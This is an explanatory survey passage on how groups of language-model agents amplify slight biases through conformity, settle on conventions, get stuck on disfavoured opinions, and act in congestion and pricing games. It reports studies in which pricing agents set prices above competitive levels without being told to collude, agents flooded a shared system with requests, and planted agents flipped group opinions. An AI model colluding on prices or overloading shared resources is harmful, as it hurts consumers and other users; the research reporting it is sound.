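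If *c* is 0.5, the share stays the same, and in a real group chance would decide which convention wins. If *c* is 0.6, the share rises every round until everyone says A. Agreement on A is then stable, but agreement on B is not, since even a few agents saying A would eventually convert the rest.

Suppose that agents with no history say A only 30 percent of the time. With *c* at 0.6, A has a majority after five more rounds and 99 percent of the group after 26. Testing agents without a history measures the 30 percent, which suggests that B will win. The outcome depends on *c*, which the tester can measure only by showing an agent a mixed history.

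In the real game, both kinds of agreement are often stable. Each then has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the group moves towards it. If the boundary between the basins lies at 40 percent A, a very large group that starts at 50 percent always ends up with A, though it would keep B if everyone started by saying B. Every run of the naming game begins with empty memories, so very large groups with the same stored responses start from the same point, follow the same path and reach the same outcome. But for Llama with "less" and "more", neither kind of agreement is stable, and large groups remain mixed.

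Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable agreement was in groups of live models by adding agents that always say the same word. In a group of 48 Llama-3-70B agents that had agreed on Q, one agent that always said M was enough to convert the rest. It took six agents that always said Q to overturn agreement on M. In groups of 24 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, whose bias was much weaker, it took five such agents in either direction. Llama-3.1 groups that started with agreement on Q switched to M without any such agents.

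### Who meets whom

Flint and colleagues acknowledge that their game captures little of the real world. Agents choose between two words, every agent in a group runs on the same model, any agent can meet any other, and the choice has no consequences outside the game. Preferences might differ in a realistic task, so a group settling on "his" does not show that its model would favour men when screening job applicants. When agents in another version gave short reasons for their choices, a bias still appeared among neutral agents and grew with group size, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur.

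In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored responses but placed the agents on networks, where each could meet only its neighbours rather than any other agent. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the word that won most often was the same on every network.

The other two were word pairs tested with GPT-4o agents, "she"/"he" and "tall"/"short". When any agent could interact with any other, 95 percent of groups of 1,000 agents and all larger groups settled on "she". When each agent had only four fixed partners, 71 percent of groups of 1,000 and every group of 100,000 settled on "he". "Tall" and "short" reversed similarly. The reversals became more reliable as the groups grew, so chance in small groups cannot explain them.

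### Whether the agents were really neutral

The 2026 study's simulations predict what each group will do from one model's responses, the pairing rule and the group's size. This counts against the usual reading of these experiments, which is that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal what a group will do. A press release on the study, by Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, takes the usual view, saying that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" such group outcomes.

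The agents tested as neutral only with an empty memory, which each agent has only before its first meeting. The four models that seemed nearly identical on "her" and "his" matched in that one state out of 1,365. They must have differed in others, because their groups were otherwise the same. After two meetings, Llama-3.1 favoured M over Q in every mirrored comparison, which is why its groups favoured M. If an agent's tendency includes what it does after a mixed history, the groups inherited that tendency, and the isolation test did not detect it.

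This explanation does not cover every case. Even a tester who had all 1,365 responses could not average them to find the group's direction, because some histories are far more common than others and their frequencies change as the game goes on. After one meeting, Llama-3.1's average response leaned very slightly towards Q, but Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a forecast based on that stage would have picked the wrong winner.

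More importantly, the same responses can produce opposite results. Llama agents have the same 1,365 probabilities in a group of four as in a group of 24, but only the larger group favours "gay". GPT-4o agents have the same probabilities whether they meet everyone or only four partners, but a different pronoun wins. Measuring an agent alone could not reveal the direction of the group's bias in these cases, because the agent has several conflicting tendencies and the group's arrangement determines which prevails. The bias towards M is best described as inheritance that the test failed to detect, while the reversals that depend on group size or network are failures of inheritance in a stronger sense.

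Measuring an agent completely is also rarely possible. With ten words instead of two, the number of memory states rises to more than 10 billion, and for agents that exchange ordinary sentences it has no practical limit. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of 16-agent networks choosing among ten letters, still used the empty-memory check, testing its model for bias with 2,000 prompts that contained no history. This check can rule out a strong preference in the first round, but not one that appears after the second or third. A tester who cannot cover every history could instead sample those that agents actually encounter, which requires running the group, or a simulation of it, at least once.

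## Conformity: the point at which a slight lean becomes a consensus

In the naming game, an agent's next word depends on which of 1,365 histories it remembers. The mathematics is much simpler if agents have no memory and each sees every other agent's current choice. Two numbers then describe an agent: how strongly it tends to follow the majority, and how strongly it prefers one option when the other agents are evenly split. Physicists have long described magnets the same way, with each atom tending to point in the same direction as the rest.

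### A model of agents that follow the majority

Suppose each agent chooses A (+1) or B (−1). The group's average choice *m* is +1 if everyone chooses A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone chooses B. Each agent conforms to the majority with strength *J* and has a private lean *h*, which is positive if it favours A. The agent's score for A is *Jm* + *h*, and its score for B is −(*Jm* + *h*).

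Agents do not always choose the option with the higher score. As with a language model's next word, a noise level controls how often they depart from it. If the noise level is 1/*β*, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta(Jm+h)}}{e^{\beta(Jm+h)}+e^{-\beta(Jm+h)}}$$

An agent's average choice is its probability of choosing A minus its probability of choosing B. This difference equals tanh[*β*(*Jm* + *h*)], where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. For small *x*, tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, and for large *x* it levels off at +1 or −1. In a very large group, chance differences between agents cancel out, so the group stops changing when

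$$m = \tanh[\beta(Jm+h)]$$

When agents have no lean (*h* = 0) and a small majority *m* exists, their next choices average about *βJ* times *m*. If *βJ* is 0.5, a majority of 55 to 45 shrinks to 52.5 to 47.5 once everyone has chosen again, and it soon disappears. If *βJ* is 1.5, the same majority grows to 57 to 43, then to 61 to 39, and stops only at 93 to 7, where the curve flattens. The threshold is *βJ* = 1, above which a chance majority grows by itself instead of fading.

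The table shows where a large group ends up if it starts from an even split and every agent leans slightly towards A (*βh* = 0.05).

| *βJ* | Final split between A and B |
|---|---|
| 0 (agents ignore one another) | 52.5 to 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 55 to 45 |
| 0.9 | 67 to 33 |
| 1 | 75 to 25 |
| 1.5 | 94 to 6 |
| 2 | 98 to 2 |

The agents have the same lean in every row. A test of single agents would show a preference of 52.5 percent, and it would take several thousand trials to reliably distinguish that from no preference.

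Above the threshold, a group can also settle against its agents' lean. When *βJ* is 1.5, a large group that starts with fewer than 45 percent choosing A falls to about 8 percent and stays there, although every agent still slightly prefers A. This would not happen if agents on their own favoured A by more than about 60 to 40, or by more than 93 to 7 when *βJ* is 3.

### Debates with three to ten agents

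Debates between language models usually involve 3 to 10 agents, too few for random variation to average out. If 11 agents each choose A 52.5 percent of the time when alone, a majority will choose B in the first round in 43 percent of groups. Strong conformity will then lead many of those groups to agree on B. As in the naming game, a slight lean reliably decides the outcome only in large groups. In small groups, consensus becomes gradually more common as conformity rises.

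Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts the model to such debates. The sampling temperature *T* serves as the noise level, and each agent sees the previous answers of *z* others:

$$m_{\text{next}} = \tanh\left[\frac{\lambda z\,m+h}{T}\right] + \text{chance}$$

Here *λ* is the agent's conformity towards each agent it can see, and the threshold is at *λz*/*T* = 1. The chance term is roughly 1/√*z* in size, which smooths the transition in a small group.

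Okawa began with two realistic tasks. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own over seven rounds. The measure of bias was the share invested in American companies. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 or six copies of GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Bias in this task meant favouring the answer from the judges' own model.

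At low temperatures, groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds and performed worse. The GPT-3.5 judges strongly favoured GPT-3.5's answers. At higher temperatures, first-round biases affected the outcome less. However, performance on the investment task is weak evidence because it measures returns over only five weeks.

Okawa then ran simpler tests on 11 models, in which agents chose between the letters O and I, or assigned a task to Jane or John. There was no correct answer, and Okawa could set the lean directly by adding a number to the model's score for one option. Low temperatures turned even weak leans into near-unanimous choices, roughly as the equation predicts.

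Near-unanimity at low temperature is not in itself evidence of conformity, because lowering the temperature magnifies private leans too. To separate the two effects, Okawa fitted the equation to the change in each group's average from one round to the next. On the Jane and John task, the models differed considerably:

- DeepSeek V3 had the strongest conformity, along with a bias of its own.
- The Llama models and the base version of Qwen had almost no gender bias but clear conformity.
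- The GPT models had negative conformity, and their biases varied more.

Agents with negative conformity tend to move away from the majority, weakening a shared lean. If *βJ* were −1, for instance, the lean in the table would produce a split of 51 to 49. It is therefore puzzling that groups of GPT-4.1 Nano were nearly unanimous at low temperatures. If their conformity was negative, each agent's sharpened lean must have produced the agreement. Yet in the investment debates, copies of the same model moved towards a consensus after reading one another's proposals. The estimates were similar on the two simple tasks, but they may not carry over to tasks where agents exchange longer answers.

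### Agreement when neither option is better

Conformity can produce agreement even when agents have no lean. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. A group started evenly split between two meaningless options. One randomly chosen agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. The researchers kept swapping the names of the options at random, which removed most of any preference for one name.

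In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing an option followed the tanh curve. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and sometimes went against small majorities. The researchers call the product *βJ* the majority force.

Full agreement requires more than a majority force of 1. When a group is almost unanimous, each agent still dissents with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2*βJ*</sup>. The expected number of dissenters among *N* agents falls below one only if

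$$\beta J > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The required value is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Between 1 and the required value, a large group stays lopsided but almost never becomes unanimous.

The majority force of most models also fell as groups grew, so each model had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The University of Konstanz's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom one person can supposedly maintain relationships. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling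 Them To* that this comparison needs caution, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

Two of these findings are hard to reconcile with Okawa's equation. In that equation, every additional visible agent strengthens the majority's pull, but De Marzo and colleagues measured a weaker pull in larger groups. The equation also implies that raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 should cut the pull to a fifth, but they found no substantial difference. This may be because much of the noise came from the prompts, which listed agents under new random names in a new order each time, and sampling temperature would not affect that noise. Whatever the explanation, a developer cannot assume that a higher temperature will weaken conformity in a particular system.

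### Groups that hold a view their agents do not favour

The equation predicts that a group above the threshold can remain on the side its agents like less. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this prediction on nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini, with 100 pairs of mostly political opinions. They again showed each agent the others' current positions, but this time they kept the models' preferences and measured them along with the majority force.

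Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 70 percent of the agents started on the opposite side, some groups stayed there and others still moved to self-identification. When 90 percent did, nearly all groups stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model's lean was strong enough that every group chose renewable energy, whatever its starting position. "Misalignment" here means settling against the preference a group shows from an even start, whatever the merits of that preference.

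The researchers estimated that Gemma groups could get stuck on the less favoured side for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. They tested the predictions on 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the less favoured side. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed there from those for which they moved back.

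Temporary influence can therefore have a lasting effect. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the ordinary agents switched to that position. They kept it after the added agents were removed, although no agent remembered anything. On the topic of energy, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect. For some opinion pairs, added agents numbering less than 10 percent of the group were enough.

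The agents' responses and the rules of interaction do not determine this kind of reversal by themselves. Two groups with identical agents, links and settings can still hold opposite views because they started differently. A tester can calculate from the agents' responses that both outcomes are possible, but must know the group's history to tell which one the group has reached. The experiments give little evidence of how often this would happen in practice. Groups that started evenly split followed their lean, so a reversal would require something else, such as earlier instructions or planted agents, to put most of the agents on the other side.

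The trend with newer models is uncertain. In the earlier study, the majority force fell as groups grew. In the three models that De Marzo and colleagues tested at different group sizes in 2026, it stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while private leans tended to weaken. Larger models followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large in only one of three families.

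### Conformity or shared preference

An observer who sees only that a group agrees cannot tell whether the agents influenced one another or all had the same preference from the start. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separates these explanations by recording how an agent's answer changes with its neighbours' answers. The agents sat on a square grid, saw only their four nearest neighbours and answered "yes" or "no" to the question of which state they would like to have. If *k* is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", the fitted rule is

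$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2(\tilde h + \tilde J k)$$

The slope measures how much each neighbour influences the agent, and the constant measures the agent's own bias. The method needs only a record of the agents' answers, so it also works for models whose internal scores are unavailable.

In all three small models that De Nobili tested, bias was far larger than the influence of a neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours. At its lowest temperature, the bias was about 2.8 and the influence of each neighbour about 0.35. At these values, an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still says "yes" 94 percent of the time. Phi-4-mini hardly responded to its neighbours at all, and Mistral 7B kept a strong bias even at high temperatures. De Nobili describes the result as "consensus by shared preference".

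The figures understate conformity because they compare the bias with the influence of only one neighbour. Four neighbours who agree, each with an influence of 0.35, exert a combined pull of 1.4 on a Llama agent, half the strength of its bias. Without a bias, a grid of this kind needs an influence of about 0.44 per neighbour before large areas of agreement form, and Llama's is not far below that.

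The answer labels probably explain part of the bias. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that language models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", so they used arbitrary letters instead. De Nobili reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" in half of the runs, which helps to reveal this preference but does not remove it from the agents' choices. De Nobili's study therefore shows that bias can dominate and how to detect it, but not that it usually dominates in other models or tasks.

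De Nobili also argues that agreement is real evidence only when the influence of other agents is at least comparable to the shared bias. The point about bias is sound, since copies with the same preference add little new evidence. But agents that copy one another also add little. Agreement is better evidence when agents can recognise good arguments or reached their answers independently.

### Why this does not contradict the theorem on debate

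Choi's theorem, that debate leaves an agent's expected belief unchanged, does not rule out the growth of a slight majority in general, because the model of Choi and colleagues makes an answer's influence proportional to the number of agents who gave it. Under this rule, if 60 percent of a large group favours A, the agents' average probability of choosing A in the next round is also 60 percent. With the tanh curve and no lean, it is 65 percent when *βJ* is 1.5 and 55 percent when *βJ* is 0.5. The proportional rule matches the tanh curve with a *βJ* of exactly 1 near an even split, but farther from an even split the tanh curve bends while the proportional rule remains a straight line.

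Average accuracy may not reveal whether a group conforms strongly. Strong conformity makes a group more accurate on questions where most agents start with the right answer, and less accurate where most start with a wrong one. If a benchmark contains enough of both, the gains and losses can cancel, leaving average accuracy flat even though the groups have become much more unanimous. A researcher would have to group the questions by whether the initial majority was right to see the effect.

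### What it costs to weaken conformity

Based on the equation, adding noise, reducing the links between agents, or mixing different models could bring a group below the threshold. All three also weaken the group's ability to build on a correct lean, because conformity amplifies both knowledge and bias.

Noise has the most direct drawback, since it makes each agent less accurate. If an agent working alone is right 80 percent of the time because the correct answer scores higher, doubling the noise level reduces its accuracy to 67 percent. The loss may be worthwhile if a shared bias does more harm, as seemed to happen in Okawa's tasks, where performance improved at higher temperatures.

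Removing links between agents made little difference to accuracy in the available data. Choi and colleagues compared debates in which agents saw all the others with debates in which they saw only some. After five rounds, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 70.5 percent with all links and 71.6 percent with fewer. For Llama 3.1-8B, it was 67.6 percent with all links and 67.5 percent with fewer. However, with fewer links, fewer agents can correct a mistake, and in the naming game of Passaro and colleagues, removing links sometimes changed which word won.

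Mixing models works because the group follows the average of the models' response curves. Suppose all agents have the slight lean from the table, but half have a *βJ* of 1.5 and the other half −0.5. A large group of these agents splits about 55 to 45, while a group of only the more conformist agents splits 94 to 6. If the other half had a *βJ* of 0.8, the average would still be above the threshold of 1.

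Okawa tested groups of three agents, using GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, and varied the lean. The final share of agents choosing the option counted as +1 ranged from 15% to 75% in groups of identical agents and from 25% to 60% in mixed groups. The equation closely predicted the mixed groups' results using only measurements from groups of identical agents.

Mixing models reduces conformity more reliably than it reduces bias. Biases cancel only if they point in different directions, but De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of their nine models tended to lean the same way on the same topics. Models from the same family resembled each other most.

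A simpler variant uses one model at several temperatures. On the investment task, Okawa compared a group of agents at temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 with a group all at 1.5. The bias measure fell from 0.918 to 0.898, with a standard error of about 0.01 on each figure, and returns rose by less than their standard error. On the judging task, both changes were also within the margin of error. So far, varying the temperature over such a narrow range has not shown a clear benefit.

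Developers can also change the agents' starting answers. Zhu and colleagues vary these answers, which makes a chance majority less likely to decide the outcome. However, this requires additional sampling and does not remove the agents' shared lean.

### More than two options

Reducing each answer to +1 or −1 makes the calculations possible but can hide important behaviour. Okawa gives a version of the equation for any number of options, in which an option gains support according to the share of agents that already favour it. Suppose agents have no lean and a pull equivalent to a *βJ* of 2.5 in the two-option model. With two options, an even split is unstable and one option soon dominates. With ten, a large group can stay evenly split indefinitely, but it can also stay at 91 percent for one option if enough agents start with that option. Tests that always begin with an even split would miss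 the 91 percent outcome.

Real answers also contain reasons, but the equations count only the agents on each side, so four agents who give the same poor argument outweigh one who has found an error in it. An agent that reads the arguments might side with the minority, and the model would treat that choice as noise. In the investment task, measuring only the share of American companies also loses information. Two portfolios with the same share may carry very different risks, so a group can agree on everything the model measures and still disagree about the decision.

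## Incentives: outcomes that no part aims at

In the naming game, every agent gains from a match, so all of them can get what they want. In many other systems, the agents have separate aims, such as earning profits for rival companies. These agents can produce a result that each of them would rather avoid, or a good result that none of them is aiming for.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each cell of the table gives the first seller's profit, then the second's.

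| | Second seller: high price | Second seller: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller: high price** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **First seller: low price** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the second seller charges the high price, the first earns 14 instead of 10 by charging the low one. If the second charges the low price, the first earns 6 instead of 2 by also charging the low price. The second seller faces the same choice, so both charge the low price and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both charged the high price. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. The pair of low prices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can do better by changing only its own choice.

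Each seller wants more profit, yet together they make the lowest total profit in the table. Their customers benefit, so an outcome that no participant wants is not always bad.

Changing the sellers' aims would change the result. If each cared about total profit, both would charge the high price. Changing the rules can have the same effect. Suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, and each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price forever. Suppose also that profit in the next round counts *δ* times as much as profit now. Undercutting earns 14 once and 6 in every later round, so keeping the high price pays if

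$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 14 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This holds when *δ* is at least 0.5. Always charging the low price is still an equilibrium, so the sellers' aims and the rules do not determine which outcome occurs.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip take longer. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) treats traffic as a game because each driver's best route depends on the congestion other drivers cause.

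Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 from Start to B. For the same reason, going from B to End is always quicker than going from A to End. Every driver therefore goes from Start to A to B to End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returns to an old route needs 85 minutes.

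The drivers have the same aim before and after the new road opens, so the change in the network explains the extra 15 minutes. Closing the road would bring the time back to 65 minutes. Limiting it to 500 drivers would lower the average slightly further, to 64.7 minutes, but the other 3,500 would each have a reason to break the limit.

When travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new road can lengthen journeys at equilibrium by at most a third. The network in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) reaches that limit, with a travel time of 1.5 when drivers split evenly between the old routes and 2 when they all take the new road.

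### Potential games

The drivers' choices push the system in a consistent direction, though not towards shorter journeys. A game is a potential game if there is a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a participant's payoff whenever only that participant changes its choice.

In the sellers' game, the potential is 4 times the number of low prices. A seller that switches from high to low always gains 4, and the potential also rises by 4. But total profit falls from 20 to 16 to 12 as the sellers switch one after the other. Every self-interested move raises the potential, whereas sellers choosing together would try to raise total profit.

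Road traffic has a potential too. Since drivers want to reduce their travel time, their moves lower it:

$$\Phi = \sum_{r}\sum_{k=1}^{T_r} t_r(k)$$

Here *T<sub>r</sub>* is the number of drivers on road *r*, and *t<sub>r</sub>*(*k*) is the travel time on that road when *k* drivers use it. When a driver switches roads, *Φ* loses the last term of the old road's sum, which is the driver's old travel time, and gains a term equal to the new travel time. A switch that saves the driver time therefore lowers *Φ* by the time saved. There are finitely many ways to distribute the drivers, so if they switch one at a time, these time-saving switches must eventually end at a Nash equilibrium.

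| | Potential | Total travel time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers split between the old routes | 220,020 | 260,000 |
| All drivers on the new road | 160,040 | 320,000 |

The two columns differ because the potential leaves out the delays that drivers cause one another. The first driver to try the new road saves 24.99 minutes and delays 2,000 others by 0.01 minutes each, a total of 20 minutes. As more drivers switch, the saving shrinks and the delays grow. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes would make the potential equal to total travel time, and self-interested drivers would then reduce that time.

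A potential makes it possible to predict which way a system will move without simulating every step. It does not always determine where the system ends up, because some potential games have several equilibria.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

Mild individual preferences can also produce a much stronger pattern in the group. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling described a model in which residents from two groups live on a grid with some empty squares. Residents are content if at least a certain share of their neighbours, say 30 percent, belongs to their own group. Otherwise they move to an empty square. At first, with residents placed at random, about half of a typical resident's neighbours are from the same group. By the time everyone is content, the share is usually around 70 percent.

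The residents' preferences do not require this much segregation. If the two groups alternated like the squares of a checkerboard, a resident away from the edge would have four neighbours out of eight from its own group, and everyone would be content. But residents move separately, and when one leaves, some of its former neighbours from the same group may fall below 30 percent and leave as well. Once clusters form, nobody inside them has a reason to move.

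This system amplifies a mild preference. If residents had no preference, nobody would move and the neighbourhoods would stay mixed. Someone who asked each resident about its preference could predict that the neighbourhoods would separate, but would greatly underestimate how much.

### Random traders in an efficient market

In a 1993 study, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much a market's success depends on the skill of its traders. They built "zero-intelligence traders", programs that made random bids and offers without memory or the ability to learn. The only restriction was a budget rule that kept buyers from bidding more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from asking for less than their costs.

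These markets achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade on average, roughly the same as markets of human traders. Without the budget rule, random traders did worse and their results varied much more.

Suppose, for example, that one buyer values an item at 10 and another at 6, while one seller has a cost of 2 and another a cost of 8. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. If trading continues until no allowed trade remains, the worst result is that the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 8 and the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 2, for a gain of 2 + 4 = 6, or 75 percent of the best. Buyers who value the item more can also bid higher, so they tend to trade first.

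The efficiency is induced, because no trader tested alone would show any tendency towards it. It comes largely from the rules. Gode and Sunder made it a rule of the market that traders never trade at a loss, but this could equally be a disposition of the traders. In a system of AI agents, the same restriction could be written into an agent's instructions or enforced by the software that checks its bids, and the results would be the same as long as the agents followed their instructions.

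### Language models on Braess's network

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 copies of GPT-4o chose routes on a network of this kind for 40 rounds. At equilibrium, a journey costs each agent 300 without the shortcut and 360 with it. The researchers varied how the prompt presented the earlier rounds.

When agents received a full transcript of everyone's choices and their own payoffs, an average of 4.7 out of 18 took the shortcut. When they received a short summary of their own choices and of how much better they could have done, an average of 17.7 took it. In an earlier experiment with people, the average was 14.8.

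Summaries generally helped agents find their individually best route, but the effect on the group depended on the network. On the network with the shortcut, summaries tended to lower payoffs. On the network without it, they raised payoffs considerably, because agents split more evenly between the two routes.

Agents with full transcripts did poorly even on the simpler network, where on average only about 15 percent of them took the less crowded route. The guarantee for potential games assumes that agents move one at a time, but these agents all chose at once. If they all see that one road was nearly empty in the last round and switch to it, they create a new traffic jam.

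### Acting at the same time

In *DPBench* (2026), agents compete for shared resources and can deadlock, meaning they block one another completely. When agents acted simultaneously, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 percent of runs and groups running on GPT-5.2 in 25 percent, compared with 13 percent for agents that acted at random. When agents took turns, the Gemini and GPT-5.2 groups never deadlocked. But groups running on Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 55 percent of runs when acting simultaneously and in 60 percent when taking turns, because the agents waited too often. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only 20 to 30 runs.

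In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to use a resource, and varied its capacity from one to six agents. If demand stayed within capacity, each agent that used the resource gained a point and each of the others lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, these payoffs were reversed.

The agents ran on small, old language models such as GPT-2, which forecast demand from recent rounds. Each agent also had a setting that determined how far it followed its forecast or did the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, agents used different models and adjusted this setting by trial and error. In the most sophisticated groups, they also formed factions.

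When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the sophisticated groups overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. When it could serve clearly more than half, the sophisticated groups almost never overloaded it and did better than the simplest group. Factions limited how many agents acted together, which reduced overload when the resource was scarce, but they slightly increased overload when it was plentiful.

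The comparison is less about intelligence than the title suggests. Each agent in the simplest group chooses at random whether to use the resource, with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and room for one, this group causes an overload in 26 percent of rounds, compared with 91.5 percent for the group with factions. But that probability already makes average demand match capacity, while the other agents know neither the capacity nor the size of the group. Some of them also start out set to act against their forecasts, so they try to use the resource when they expect it to be overloaded. Johnson reports that in separate tests of the same game, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than smaller ones.

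More capable models can also fail to cooperate when the rules don't discourage cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten identical agents on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping others. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, while groups of the less capable o3-mini achieved 50 percent. Across eight models, capability hardly predicted cooperation, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

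Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme overload. Agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Copies of one model often act alike even without conforming to one another, so a choice harmless for one agent can overwhelm a shared system. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could communicate, but they all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

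### Pricing agents

Research on automated pricing began with simpler programs. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards by trial and error, can set prices above the competitive level without being told to. The programs appeared to punish price cuts by cutting their own prices, much like the sellers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But they needed long training, which made them impractical for many companies.

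Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could communicate only through their prices. In 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, they reached prices above the competitive level. The version that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than the other, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor sells more.

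In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the version that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 at the one-round Nash equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist selling both products.

A GPT-4 agent without a competitor found the most profitable price in all three test runs. Competition should remove much of a seller's tendency to charge that price, but it removed only some of that tendency in these agents. In this sense, the high prices are an example of a tendency of the parts persisting in the combined system.

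The agents' reasoning contributes to this. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. Changing the agents' aims had less effect than expected. When they were told to value early profit over later profit, the average price was 1.685 instead of 1.689.

A stronger change did work in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026). They told some DeepSeek-R1 agents to care about long-term profit and others to care only about short-term profit.

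| Agents in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Making both agents short-sighted removed the high prices. Similarly, in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Gemini agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Having more sellers also helped, since five patient sellers charged close to the competitive price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help, because the smaller one followed the larger one's high prices.

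Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the information given to agents can matter as much as their instructions. In their market, the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Consumers got 15 percent of the gains from trade when agents set a price every round and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Consumers got 95 percent when agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds.

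To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with less similar products. Having agents produce probabilities instead of a single price had no effect. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and doing both reduced it further. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely.

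Summaries moved agents closer to the Nash equilibrium here and on Goodyear's road network. That made the agents worse off on the road with the shortcut. It makes sellers worse off and customers better off in a market.

Neither hiding prices nor adding sellers is a reliable remedy. In one of Bichler's runs, an agent that could not see its rival's high prices followed them upward anyway, because it noticed that it still made sales. In another, four agents with full information settled at the highest allowed price. (Competition may also drive out the sellers whose agents earn less, which the section on selection covers.)

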